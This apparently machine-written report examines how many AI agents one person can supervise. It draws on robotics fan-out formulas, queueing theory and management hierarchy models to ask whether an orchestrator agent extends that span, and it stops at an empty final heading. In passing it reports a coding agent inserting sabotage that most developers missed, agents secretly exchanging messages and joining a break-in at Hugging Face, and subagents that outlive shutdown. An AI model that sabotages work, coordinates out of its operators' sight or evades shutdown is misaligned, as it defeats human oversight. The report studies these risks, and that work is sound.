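# How many AI agents one person can supervise, and what an orchestrator agent changes

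## What it means for one person to supervise many agents

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for people who run several coding agents at once, and illustrates it with an imagined developer who has three agents working on two projects. One agent is writing a data-import program and has stopped to ask whether the program should report a failure when it skips a record. Another has finished a change to a support website and is waiting for the developer to confirm it. The third is still running. The developer reviews the finished change first, so the agent with the question sits idle. The delay is trivial here, but with thirty agents, more than one would need the developer at the same time far more often, and each time some work would be left waiting or unexamined.

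People have long supervised automatic machinery. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) starts from Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, in which an operator becomes a supervisor as automation grows, giving up moment-to-moment control and working mainly before and after the automated part. AI agents have brought the same change to programming and office work. Starting another agent is easy, but the person who has to direct and check it still has the same amount of attention. Many systems therefore add an agent that manages the others on the person's behalf. Whether this lets one person supervise more agents equally well is an open question.

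An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as code, browsers or messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents by the loop they follow, in which they plan a step, act, observe the outcome and repeat. A specialist agent does one kind of task, or one part of a larger task. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents, collects their results and reports to a person. An escalation is a question, decision or problem that an agent passes up to an orchestrator or a person.

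Missed escalations matter as much as those that reach the supervisor. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain prose, with no departure city or cabin class. The booking agent fills both gaps with what is usual for the firm's executives and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the handoff had been a form with visible empty fields, the booking agent would have stopped and sent the question back up. A supervisor who sees few escalations therefore can't tell from their number alone whether the agents are coping well or guessing.

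A person's supervision span is the number of agents they can supervise while still noticing and correcting errors to a stated standard. The idea comes from "span of control", a management term for the number of workers one manager can manage effectively. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) apply it to AI in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, asking how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and "with an acceptably low error rate". The limit on errors is the most important part of this definition. One developer whom Long and colleagues interviewed described handing small, isolated issues to 20 cloud sessions, but this doesn't establish how many agents the developer could supervise to that standard. Fan-out, a related measure from robotics, is the number of robots one operator can keep working.

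### The supervisor's four jobs

Supervising an agent involves giving it instructions, answering its questions, checking its results and stopping it when something goes wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an ordinary user has to do most of this at once while also pursuing the goal for which they started the agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) divides the work into seven positions, from setting a goal to investigating an incident, and notes that the information a person sees, the delay and the workload differ between them. Even the four tasks above show why it is hard to give a single number for how many agents one person can supervise.

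A developer can only use as many agents as there are separable tasks, because two agents that edit the same file can undo each other's changes. One of the 14 developers interviewed by Long and colleagues found that reconciling overlapping work in one code repository took longer than doing the tasks in sequence would have. Instructions to an agent also have to include more than instructions to a colleague. A human subordinate picks up plans and values from the organisation, and a manager can ask whether the subordinate sees why something matters. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that a person delegating to an AI agent has to spell out such reasons beforehand. This work comes mostly before the run starts, and it grows with the number of distinct tasks.

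Agents' questions are hard to notice in time. Eight of the 14 developers usually ran three sessions at once, and only the one with the cloud workflow had run more than eight. Even with so few sessions, requests for clarification and errors were the signals they missed most consistently, and they would return to a session to find it stuck. Answering also takes effort, because the developer must first recall what that agent was doing. One had forgotten the instructions given in the first window before getting back to it.

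Checking limits the number of agents one person can supervise more than any other task does, if it means reading everything. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produce 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) per second, while a person reads about 5. A single agent writing continuously is therefore six to nine times as fast as its reader. Agents do pause, and much of what they write doesn't need to be read, but supervising more than one still requires summaries, samples or automatic tests. Supervising only one agent doesn't guarantee a good check either. In another experiment they cite, 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted.

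To stop an agent, a person needs enough time to intervene and a shutdown signal that reaches any agents it has launched. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on remote supervision and reports that the time available to intervene is among the strongest predictors of how well a person takes over, often ahead of experience. More automation also tends to lower situation awareness, or knowing what the supervised agents are doing, what it means and what will probably happen next. The person then needs some of the available time to work that out, and it is too late to intervene once the agent has sent the payment or deleted the database. Reid and colleagues warn that specialist agents may keep running, unseen, after someone shuts down the agent that launched them, unless the shutdown signal passes down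 the chain.

An experiment by Long and colleagues suggests that these limits can be eased separately. Sixteen developers worked through six small programming tickets in each of two 20-minute blocks, once with the researchers' tool and once with an ordinary coding assistant. The tool maps which tasks depend on each other, records every session and shows on a dashboard which agent needs attention. It has no orchestrator, so the developer still launches and answers each agent directly. With the tool, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.3 to 3.3 and developers finished tickets 63% faster. The better displays helped developers plan and notice when agents needed attention, but their sense of control, and of success in redirecting an agent, did not improve significantly.

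The experiment was small, most participants were new to running agents in parallel, and control was measured only by their own ratings. It also left out reviewing and merging code, where developers do much of their checking. The gain of one agent therefore refers only to how many agents people kept busy. The experiment did not measure how many errors they missed.

Whichever of the four jobs reaches its limit first sets the span for a given piece of work. Where tests can confirm a result, the limit may be how many separate tasks the work can be split into. For agents that move money, it may be the few seconds someone has to intervene. Tomašev and colleagues also expect the span to vary with the goal, the domain and how serious a mistake would be. They suggest that critical tasks may justify close and expensive oversight, while routine ones can do with less.

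### In the loop and on the loop

The demands of supervising a given number of agents also depend on what happens when the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, an action waits until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, actions proceed while a person watches and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the person a gate in the first arrangement and a switch in the second. An older scale of automation places the two at neighbouring levels. At one level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it allows a limited time for a veto. Baum and Laux see a difference in kind, because only the second arrangement lets actions proceed without the person.

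One person can hold both positions towards a single machine. In Baum and Laux's example, a self-driving car asks its occupant to confirm each lane change, which makes the occupant a gate, but it picks its own route unless the occupant overrides it. Emergency braking happens too fast for the occupant to confirm or override, but someone can adjust its sensitivity in advance, which Baum and Laux also count as oversight.

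Supervising too many agents is easier to notice with a gate than with a switch. An overloaded gate leaves agents idle and requests queuing, while an overloaded switch lets through actions that nobody looked at, and these may go unnoticed until one of them causes harm. A gate can also fail without anyone noticing, with a human still in the loop on paper, because people who approve one request after another tend to stop examining them, a habit known as approval fatigue. Richard and colleagues observe that once a person approves nearly every recommendation, the system is in effect making the decisions.

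### Two arrangements and a test

Suppose a person works with twelve specialist agents. The person can supervise them all directly, which means writing twelve sets of instructions, handling twelve streams of questions and results, and being the only one who knows how the parts fit together. Or the person can supervise one orchestrator agent, which supervises the twelve specialists. The person then states the overall goal, receives a report, and learns of a problem among the specialists only if the orchestrator mentions it.

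In the second picture, the instructions, questions and checks are still there, but some now take place between agents, so the person seems to have less to do. Mitchell and colleagues note that systems of this type have their own failures, such as when one agent doesn't supply information that another needs, or doesn't ask for information it needs itself. Somebody may also have to check the orchestrator.

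A layer extends the span if one person supervises more agents while errors are caught as often as before. It moves the bottleneck if the time or the errors shift to a review queue, to checks on the orchestrator, or to other staff, or if customers or colleagues find the errors after release.

Some invented figures illustrate the test. Four agents finish 40 tasks a day, four of the results contain a serious error, and the supervisor catches three. An orchestrator is then added and the number of agents triples, giving twelve agents, 120 tasks and twelve errors a day. To meet the standard, the supervisor and the orchestrator must still catch three quarters of the errors, which is now nine. If they do, and nobody works longer hours, the orchestrator has extended the supervisor's span. If they catch only six, three errors that they needed to catch are released. If they catch nine because a colleague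 now spends every afternoon checking the orchestrator's reports, the supervision time has shifted to the colleague. Catching nine still leaves three missed errors a day, up from one, so where a single error would be catastrophic, a supervisor may also have to keep the number of missed errors from rising.

Organisations can measure most of this. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors in the work that reaches human reviewers and recording how many the reviewers catch under their actual workload. They also recommend tracking how long items have been waiting in the queue, how long reviewers spend on each item and how often they overrule the system. Running the same planted errors through both arrangements would test extension almost directly.

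Informal work that nobody lists as part of the job is harder to track. Richard and colleagues imagine a military headquarters where separate agents draw up plans for supply, strikes and intelligence collection, and an orchestrator combines them. Each plan is sound by itself, but the plans may assume different positions for the same troops. Staff officers used to do this coordinating by talking to one another, and in doing so they also checked one another's work. When the orchestrator takes over the coordination, those conversations stop and the officers lose that check. The scenario is hypothetical, but it describes a loss that a comparison of working hours would count as a saving.

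Relocating the work can still be worthwhile, for example if an hour of a specialist reviewer's time frees three hours of a manager's. But the number of agents the manager supervises doesn't describe the whole organisation.

### For and against the extra layer

In *OrchVis*, a proposal for a visual interface to an orchestrator and its agents, Zhou (2025) cites a survey of robot swarm research which found that the effort a person needs to coordinate agents directly grows at least in proportion to their number. Zhou argues that an orchestrator "can substantially reduce this complexity", and that the person should work at a strategic level, agreeing on the goals at the start and looking into the details only when something needs correcting. Zhou adds that people already look at outcomes first and examine the process only when a result appears wrong.

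That is a reasonable account of how busy people delegate. Delegating this way gives the least protection against results that look right but are wrong. Zhou's paper describes a design and leaves the study of actual users to future work, so its claim about effort is still a prediction. It gives no figures on errors.

Tom Davenport, co-author of a book on AI agents, takes nearly the opposite view. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) argues that agents need a human in the loop to behave well, and that this is possible only for a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten". By "in the loop" he means watching as well as approving. He writes that no person or group of people could keep track of everything a larger group of agents does, and he wants governments to outlaw large swarms. He does not accept agents as monitors of other agents, noting that the Google DeepMind researchers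 who favour this admit they do not yet know how it would work.

Davenport's main evidence is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then took part in the attack. This is strong evidence that large groups of agents can do things their operators neither intended nor noticed in time. It doesn't establish a limit of ten agents, because it provides no evidence about groups of fifteen or fifty, and Davenport reports no measurement that would establish one. It also doesn't test the effect of an orchestrator, because nobody had set these agents to work under one.

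Zhou and Davenport both hold that a person cannot directly manage a large number of agents, but they disagree about whether an agent's report can replace looking at the work oneself. Zhou's argument is about how much effort supervision takes, while Davenport's is about what the supervisor knows, and both could be right about the same system. An orchestrator might halve the effort while leaving the person with a less complete idea of what the agents are doing. Whether errors then get through depends on which ones the orchestrator catches and what it reports to the person.

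## Robots and drones under one operator: the first measured limits

Robotics researchers estimated how many machines one person can run about two decades before developers began running several coding agents at once. Their simulated robots and drones could do far less than a current AI agent, but the operators had a similar problem. Several machines were working, any of them might stop at any moment, and the operator could deal with only one at a time. This work produced fan-out, a formula that researchers still use and correct.

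### From attention to a number of robots

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, first describe a single robot that makes good progress after an instruction until it reaches the end of its path or runs into a tree. Neglect time (NT) is how long the operator can leave the robot alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then spends getting it going again.

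Each robot therefore goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT, and it occupies the operator for the IT part. The share of the operator's time that one robot takes up is

IT / (NT + IT)

If that share is one fifth, the operator has time for five robots. Fan-out (FO) is one divided by the share:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a search robot runs for 60 seconds by itself and then needs 15 seconds of attention. It takes up 15 of every 75 seconds, or 20% of the operator's time, and the fan-out is 60/15 + 1 = 5 robots. The "+1" is the robot the operator is currently dealing with. After restarting one robot, the operator spends 60 seconds on the other four, and by then the first is stopping again, so the operator never gets a break. No robot has to wait in this example, but only because they all run for exactly 60 seconds and stop in turn.

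Fan-out rises if robots can work alone for longer or if each interaction is shorter, but improving one can worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes instructions in formal logic and might work alone for a long time, but writing those instructions could take so long that the robot would need more attention overall. A higher fan-out also isn't always better. Slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it also slows the search.

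### Why Olsen and Wood stopped using neglect time

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) first tried to measure neglect time directly. They put a simulated robot in a random place, gave it a random goal and timed how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. Operators consistently left the robots alone for less time than this.

Videotapes of the sessions showed why. When operators saw a robot heading for a dead end, they redirected it before it got there. They often didn't trust the robots to get around small obstacles, so they set short, easy goals. They also watched robots that were moving well, and time spent watching a robot doesn't count as neglect even though the robot is working.

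Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time (AT), which runs from an operator's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their version of the formula is

FO = AT / IT

The two versions are linked by activity time, which is neglect time plus any part of the interaction during which the robot keeps moving. A car moves the whole time someone is steering it, so its activity time is NT + IT, and both formulas give the same answer. A factory robot stands still while someone sets it up, so its activity time equals its neglect time and the "+1" disappears.

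Activity time is easier to record and fitted the experiments better. But it depends on both the robot's ability and the operator's trust in it, since a nervous operator who intervenes early shortens the activity time of even a capable robot.

### What takes up the operator's time

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts. The operator chooses which robot to help, recovers its context (what it was doing and what has gone wrong), works out a solution and gives the command. In their experience, giving the command took only a small part of that time.

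Choosing a robot takes longer when there are more to look over. Recovering context also takes longer, because a larger team gets into more varied situations and the operator has more to remember. For example, an operator who sees through a robot's front camera has to recall or search again for what lies behind the robot. The time needed to work out a solution depends mainly on how hard the problem is and how much the robot can do for itself.

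Interaction time therefore depends on the size of the team as well as on the robot. If adding robots to the team in the earlier example lengthens each interaction from 15 to 20 seconds, the fan-out falls from five to four. Olsen and Goodrich think recovering context is probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. They give no measurement for this, but software developers have to recover context too. Seven of the 14 developers Long and colleagues interviewed kept written logs of their sessions, partly so they could pick up where they had left off.

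### Eighteen robots in a maze

Olsen and Wood tested the formula by having people use robots to search simulated mazes for hidden targets. Early participants, who were paid for their time, sometimes made little effort, so the researchers organised races with cash prizes. Eight people competed in each round, each with 18 robots, more than anyone could use. The researchers then measured the average number of robots moving.

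The robots came in three types with identical controls. The simplest stopped at any obstacle, the second bounced off and tried to continue, and the most capable planned a path around the obstacles it could see.

| Type of robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Fan-out, 35% obstacles, small display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
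| Plans a path | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

So one person could keep between one and nine robots moving, depending on the robot, the maze and the screen. Olsen and Wood couldn't observe interaction time, since most of it happens in the operator's head, so they calculated it from fan-out and activity time. If the formula is right, interaction time should depend on the controls, not the type of robot. On the full-size display, it did not differ significantly between the three types. On the small display, where people had to scroll, it rose by 25% to 46%.

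Another round of races varied the robots' speed. As the bouncing robots became five times faster, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62, and the calculated effort per interaction fell from 3.51 to 2.53. Effort would fall if choosing a robot and recovering its context were easier with fewer robots active. The drop also means that the simple formula, which assumes a constant interaction time, is only an approximation.

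The best-case figure of nine is the number of robots in motion. Motion was a fair measure of progress in these mazes because a moving robot always got closer to its goal and robots never crashed. The experiment had no errors for a tired or distracted operator to miss.

### The point where more robots stop helping

A more direct way to find the limit is to enlarge the team until the results stop improving. Olsen and Wood describe this plateau but considered it impractical to measure, because every team size needs many trials. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues later reported such a measurement in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (2011). Sixteen people each ran teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots, which had eight minutes to fetch objects from a building and get out. Operators gained a point for every object and lost one for every robot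 still inside at the end.

The number of objects collected peaked at about six robots, but the number of robots lost rose steadily with team size. The score was best with four to six. How many robots one person can supervise therefore depends on which errors matter. Six robots would suit someone who cared only about collecting objects, but two would be better if losing a robot were unacceptable.

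People don't reliably notice when they have more machines than they can manage. Operators could have avoided the decline with eight robots by leaving two parked outside, but only three did. Most sent too many robots into the building and then spent the last minute trying to get them out, often without an object.

Crandall and colleagues then tried to solve this with software. They calculated which robot an operator should attend to at each stage of the mission, and their model predicted that following this schedule would raise an eight-robot team's score by nearly three points. Twelve new participants tried three versions: one in which they chose the robots themselves, one in which the software recommended robots, and one in which it chose for them. Scores did not differ significantly between the versions.

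One reason is that each interaction took about 1.6 seconds longer when the software chose the robot than when the operator did. Operators who hadn't picked a robot themselves sometimes needed more time to understand its situation. Olsen and Goodrich had warned of this in 2003, noting that a person may not know why the system selected a particular robot. The extra time offset some of the work operators saved by not having to choose. An orchestrator that decides which agent a person should look at next could have the same effect.

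The model was also fragile. A computer upgrade between the two studies made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the time for a visual search task from 20 to 15 seconds. That change was enough to make the original predictions inaccurate.

### Adding the time that robots wait

The original formula has no place for a robot that needs help and doesn't get it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time (WT):

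FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Some waiting comes from queues, when two drones need help at once and the operator can attend to only one. The rest comes from lost situation awareness, when a drone needs help and the operator doesn't realise it. This can happen even when the operator is idle. If the robots in the earlier example wait 15 seconds on average, the fan-out falls from five to 60/(15 + 15) + 1 = 3.

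Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in a simulated mission against enemy air defences. Twelve people, most of them with military or piloting experience, each supervised four drones in two half-hour sessions. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves, and the operators changed the plans when unexpected events required it. One session had seven such events and the other had 13.

Three participants worked at each of four levels of automation. The lowest level gave them a table of times and targets, and the second displayed the same information as a timeline. The third also highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended ways to relieve them. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. The operator was then a human on the loop for the weapons but still had to change routes.

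Lost situation awareness caused an average delay of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues. Some operators forgot to fire and left a drone circling, while others let one fly into a danger zone. Including all the waiting lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of automation. Even at the highest level, where operators only had to handle exceptions, predicted capacity fell by 36% because they failed to notice some of the exceptions.

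In the busier session, operators using the version with recommendations became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and neglected what the drones were doing at that moment. They had longer queues than operators who had only the plain timeline, and they lost more time through lack of awareness than those at the highest level of automation. Cummings and Mitchell had expected the recommendations to keep operators engaged and aware of their drones.

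These percentages are changes in a formula's output. Every participant had four drones, so the experiment did not test how many they could have managed. The waits it recorded might have been shorter with two drones and longer with six. Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula as an upper limit rather than an exact prediction, and caution that 12 people are too few to generalise from. They inferred lost awareness from inactivity while a drone needed help, so they could not distinguish someone thinking about the problem from someone who had missed it. But lost awareness made up 63% of all the delay in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one, so its share would still be large if some of that delay was misclassified.

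Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, used mathematics and simulations to reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the largest workable team is always at least as big as fan-out predicts. When running times vary, an operator with exactly that many robots will sometimes have nothing to do because all of them are running, which leaves time to handle an extra robot. Good scheduling also helps.

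Both results can be true. Mau asks how many robots can benefit from one person's time, and it may be worth letting some wait to keep that person busy. But treating the operator as a resource to be scheduled leaves out the main problem in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, which was that people overlooked drones that needed attention. A constantly busy operator is also a bad sign when waiting is dangerous, as it is for a drone over enemy territory.

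### Why 70% busy is already a lot

Utilisation is the share of a person's working time spent supervising. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once their utilisation exceeded 70%. The original formula allows 100%. In the earlier example, each robot takes up 20% of the operator's time, so a 70% limit would allow three robots instead of five, because a fourth would bring utilisation to 80%.

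Queueing theory helps explain why trouble starts well before an operator is busy 100% of the time. In the textbook model, requests arrive at random, one person answers them, and some take longer than others. If that person is busy half the time, the average request waits as long as it takes to handle one. At 70% the wait is 2.3 times the handling time, and at 90% it is nine times. Waits grow less steeply in a small team, because a robot that is already waiting can't make another request, but they still grow as the operator's spare time runs out. Sudden surges of requests lengthen them further. A busy operator also has little time to check machines that haven't sent a request, and so begins to lose situation awareness.

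The 70% figure is a rule of thumb that counts an hour of easy confirmations the same as an hour of difficult replanning. Operators' awareness can also decline well below that limit, when they have too little to do and become bored or complacent.

### What the robot can do and what the operator expects

Olsen and Wood found that operators intervene early when they don't trust a robot. Their activity time measure included this effect but didn't explain it. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) replaces neglect time with two measures, the time a robot can actually work by itself and the time the operator believes it can. The robot's real ability sets an upper bound on fan-out. The further the operator's estimate is from that ability, the further the fan-out people achieve falls below the bound.

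One operator can handle five robots that each run for 60 seconds and need 15 seconds of attention. If the operator expects them to last only 30 seconds and always returns that early, the operator attends to each robot every 45 seconds and has time for only three. If the operator expects them to last 90 seconds, each robot stands idle for 30 seconds before the operator returns.

In their experiment, Perkins and colleagues found that the two most common older models overestimated fan-out and that the new model came closer. A follow-up, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), again found the new model more accurate than two earlier ones, this time with less predictable surroundings and robot behaviour. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes the same group's method of studying such estimates. Players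 direct robots that collect keys to open a series of locks. They can't watch the robots continuously, so they rely on countdown timers based on their own estimates of how long each robot will work alone.

A more capable robot therefore doesn't raise fan-out by itself. Perkins (2025) draws this conclusion from three experiments in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, and adds that commands to whole groups allow larger teams but make individual robots harder to see and direct. If a company replaces its agents with better ones but its staff keep checking at the old intervals, the extra ability is wasted, and if staff overestimate the new agents, they will check on them too late.

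### Where language-model agents differ from robots

The robots in most of these experiments were alike and worked independently, so if one drone was late, the others could carry on. An AI agent may be writing a function that three other agents need, and if it has to wait for an answer, they all wait. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors in long agent runs, also describes cascades, in which one error influences several later events. Developers try to make agents more independent by dividing up the work, as 11 of the 14 interviewed by Long and colleagues did. Specialist agents also differ in what they can do. Olsen and Goodrich had noted that context is harder to recover with a mixed team of robots, because the operator has to adjust to each robot's abilities.

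Failure was easy to see in the mazes, because a robot that needed help stopped moving. Olsen and Wood recognised that progress would be harder to judge in more intelligent robots. A coding agent that has misunderstood its task can go on producing plausible code for an hour. That hour counts as activity time, so the longer the misunderstanding lasts, the higher the calculated fan-out. Neglect time should end when the agent's work goes wrong, but often nobody knows when that happened. Even a stuck agent may be hard to notice. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, one developer had assigned other agents to detect when an agent was "hung or stuck in place".

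The robots' tasks were also short. Crandall and colleagues' missions lasted eight minutes, and a robot needed a new instruction several times in each. An agent that works for hours has a much longer neglect time. But ten hours of work usually takes longer to check than one hour of work, which limits how much longer runs raise fan-out unless something other than the person does part of the checking. If an agent runs for ten hours and needs only five minutes of attention, the formula gives 121 agents per person. Suppose instead that each interaction takes five minutes plus a tenth of the time the agent has been running. With one-hour runs, the interaction takes 11 minutes and the fan-out is about 6.5. With ten-hour runs, it takes 65 minutes and the fan-out is about 10. Under this assumption, the fan-out never exceeds 11, however long the agents run.

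Many organisations avoid the problem by keeping runs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. The paper also reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, so a reviewer would have about a third more to read with the first system for the same amount of work.

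## Layers of management in firms: passing up exceptions and losing control

Firms faced the limits of one person's attention long before robotics laboratories did, and they usually responded by adding a layer of managers. An orchestrator is the same kind of layer. Management writers and economists have worked out, mostly in theory, what such a layer saves and loses.

### Counting relationships

In 1933 the management consultant V. A. Graicunas tried to explain why managers become overloaded so quickly. His paper, which also appears in *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937), starts with a supervisor, Tom, and two subordinates, Dick and Harry. Tom has a relationship with each of them. He can also talk to Dick with Harry present, or to Harry with Dick present, and he has to bear in mind what each thinks of the other. That makes six relationships. With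 n subordinates, the total is

n(2ⁿ/2 + n − 1)

Graicunas calculated that a manager with four subordinates has 44 relationships to deal with, one with five has 100, and one with twelve has 24,708. He concluded that a manager should have at most five direct subordinates, and probably only four.

The arithmetic is right, but the limit doesn't follow from it. Graicunas assumes that a supervisor can watch at most 12 relationships between subordinates and 28 with groups of them, which are the numbers for a team of four. A supervisor who could watch 20 and 75 would have a limit of five. The total also depends on the counting method, since Graicunas's alternative, which counts each combination once, gives 21 relationships for four subordinates instead of 44. Many of the possible groups in a large team never meet, so they take up none of the manager's time.

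Graicunas allows larger teams where subordinates' work doesn't overlap, and this exception is more useful than the paper's limit. His example is a British general in the First World War who had six direct subordinates, three of whom led similar infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. Twelve agents fixing unrelated bugs are like those brigades, but if the twelve were building one program, any of the 66 pairs among them might make conflicting changes.

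Modern firms vary their spans in much the same way. McKinsey's *How to identify the right 'spans of control' for your organization* recommends three to five subordinates for a vice president whose staff do varied work that takes years to learn, and 15 or more for a call-centre manager, who typically handles only the calls that operators pass up. McKinsey based these ranges on its experience with clients and gives no error rates for them.

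### Passing up exceptions

In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano built a general model of arrangements like the call centre's, in which workers deal with routine problems and pass the rest to someone who knows more. In a later talk, *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (Garicano, 2025), he gives the examples of junior and senior hospital doctors, and of line workers and engineers. The purpose is to keep routine cases away from experts, whose time is scarce.

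Let F be the share of problems that workers solve themselves. Let h be the time a manager spends on each problem passed up, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on one problem. Each worker then takes up h(1 − F) of the manager's time, and the manager's span is

n = 1 / (h(1 − F))

Suppose a worker spends an hour on each problem and the manager spends 15 minutes on each one passed up. If workers solve 60% of their problems, the manager can support 10 workers. At 80% the span is 20, and at 90% it is 40. The span doubles each time the unsolved share halves, so a small improvement adds the most to the span when workers are already good. Like the fan-out formula, this calculation divides the manager's time by the time each subordinate takes up, but here that time depends on how much the subordinate knows.

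The formula works only if workers know when they are stuck. In the model, a worker who can't solve a problem produces nothing and asks for help, so no wrong answer is mistaken for a right one. AI agents sometimes produce wrong answers that look right. A guess like the booking agent's ticket from the wrong airport would count as a solved problem, which would inflate both F and the calculated span.

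*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) adds hallucination (confident false output) to a model of this type. In a version where AI also speeds up work, a firm that adopts AI switches to more knowledgeable workers at the same time, and its managers' spans jump. The firm switches partly because these workers expose fewer tasks to hallucination. The increase in spans depends on people at the bottom who know enough to do without the AI's answer, and a team made up entirely of agents has no such people.

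### Losing control

Garicano's formula measures the time that a layer saves. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, was concerned with what the layer loses. Control loss is the part of a superior's intention, or of the facts below, that disappears in passing through a layer. If each layer carries out a fraction a of what the layer above intended, N layers carry out

a × a × ... × a = aᴺ

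When a = 0.9, the first layer below the top carries out 90% of the original intention, the second 81% and the third 73%.

Williamson took the mechanism from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who passed stories and drawings along chains of people in his experiments. After 18 people had each copied the previous person's drawing, an owl had become a recognisable cat, though the copyists were not trying to change it. Control loss likewise occurs even when subordinates share their superior's goals. It affects reports going up as well as instructions going down.

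Fewer layers are not always better, because a manager with fewer subordinates has more time for each. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) compares two ways of managing 100 workers. Instructions pass through two layers if each manager has ten subordinates, and three if each has five. If managers of ten get 90% of their intentions carried out at each layer, 81% of the top manager's intentions are carried out after two layers. The three-layer organisation does better if managers of five get more than about 93% carried out at each layer.

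The person with twelve specialist agents faces the same choice. If an orchestrator carries out 90% of what the person meant, and the specialists carry out 90% of what the orchestrator meant, then the specialists carry out 81% of what the person meant. Briefing all twelve directly is better only if each specialist would carry out more than 81% of what the person meant while the person is also dealing with the other eleven.

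Economists have disputed whether the losses must accumulate. Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that effective monitoring can correct errors along the chain. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that a copy can't be more faithful than its original. Their objection applies when each recipient has only the previous person's version, as with a rumour. But a software system can give every specialist the person's original brief along with the orchestrator's assignment. Specialists can then compare the two, and tests written from the brief can catch departures from it.

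They also have to speak up when the two differ. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They argue that current models have a wide zone because they comply with almost anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so small misunderstandings can pass down a chain of agents unchallenged. Using a single number a also gives all losses equal weight, although losing a formatting preference matters much less than losing an instruction not to touch the customer database.

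### When AI takes the worker's or the manager's place

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI agents to Garicano's model. All the agents have the same knowledge, and each can do whatever a person with that knowledge could. Computing power is plentiful, so human time is the constraint. Firms choose whether to use agents as workers, which attempt problems, or as solvers, which help with the problems workers pass up.

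If the AI knows about as much as the people who used to be workers, firms use it as a worker. Some human workers become solvers, and the most knowledgeable solvers supervise agents. Their teams shrink because they used to supervise the best human workers, who knew more than the AI does and asked for help less often. Solvers who used to supervise less knowledgeable workers get larger teams.

If the AI knows as much as the people who were solvers before it arrived, firms use it as a solver, and some human experts move down into routine work. The remaining human solvers have larger teams than before, because the workers under them, human or AI, know more.

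The values that Ide and Talamàs use in their illustrations, where each request takes half as long as a worker's own attempt, imply that the most knowledgeable solver supports about 8.5 human workers before AI. The same person supports about 3.5 agents that can solve 42.5% of problems, or about 13 agents that can solve 85%. Replacing staff with agents therefore widens a manager's span only if the agents need less help than the staff did. These results assume an idealised market in which everyone can see exactly how much each worker and agent knows, and a supervisor of real agents seldom has that information.

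In the model, no firm puts AI in both layers, because an AI solver can solve only the problems that an AI worker has already solved. By this reasoning, an orchestrator built on the same AI model as its specialists could not help when one of them is stuck.

That conclusion depends on treating knowledge as a single scale. *The Turing Valley* (2024) models people and AI as having two kinds of knowledge, so neither has to know everything the other does. A layer can then help by directing problems to whoever can solve them, or by combining knowledge to solve problems neither could solve alone. The same mathematics also applies to two different AI models. An orchestrator that has read the person's brief, or the other specialists' results, may know things that a stuck specialist doesn't, even if both run on the same model. It can also keep track of twelve tasks when the person has no time to, which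 helps even without superior knowledge.

### Adding an orchestrator: a worked example

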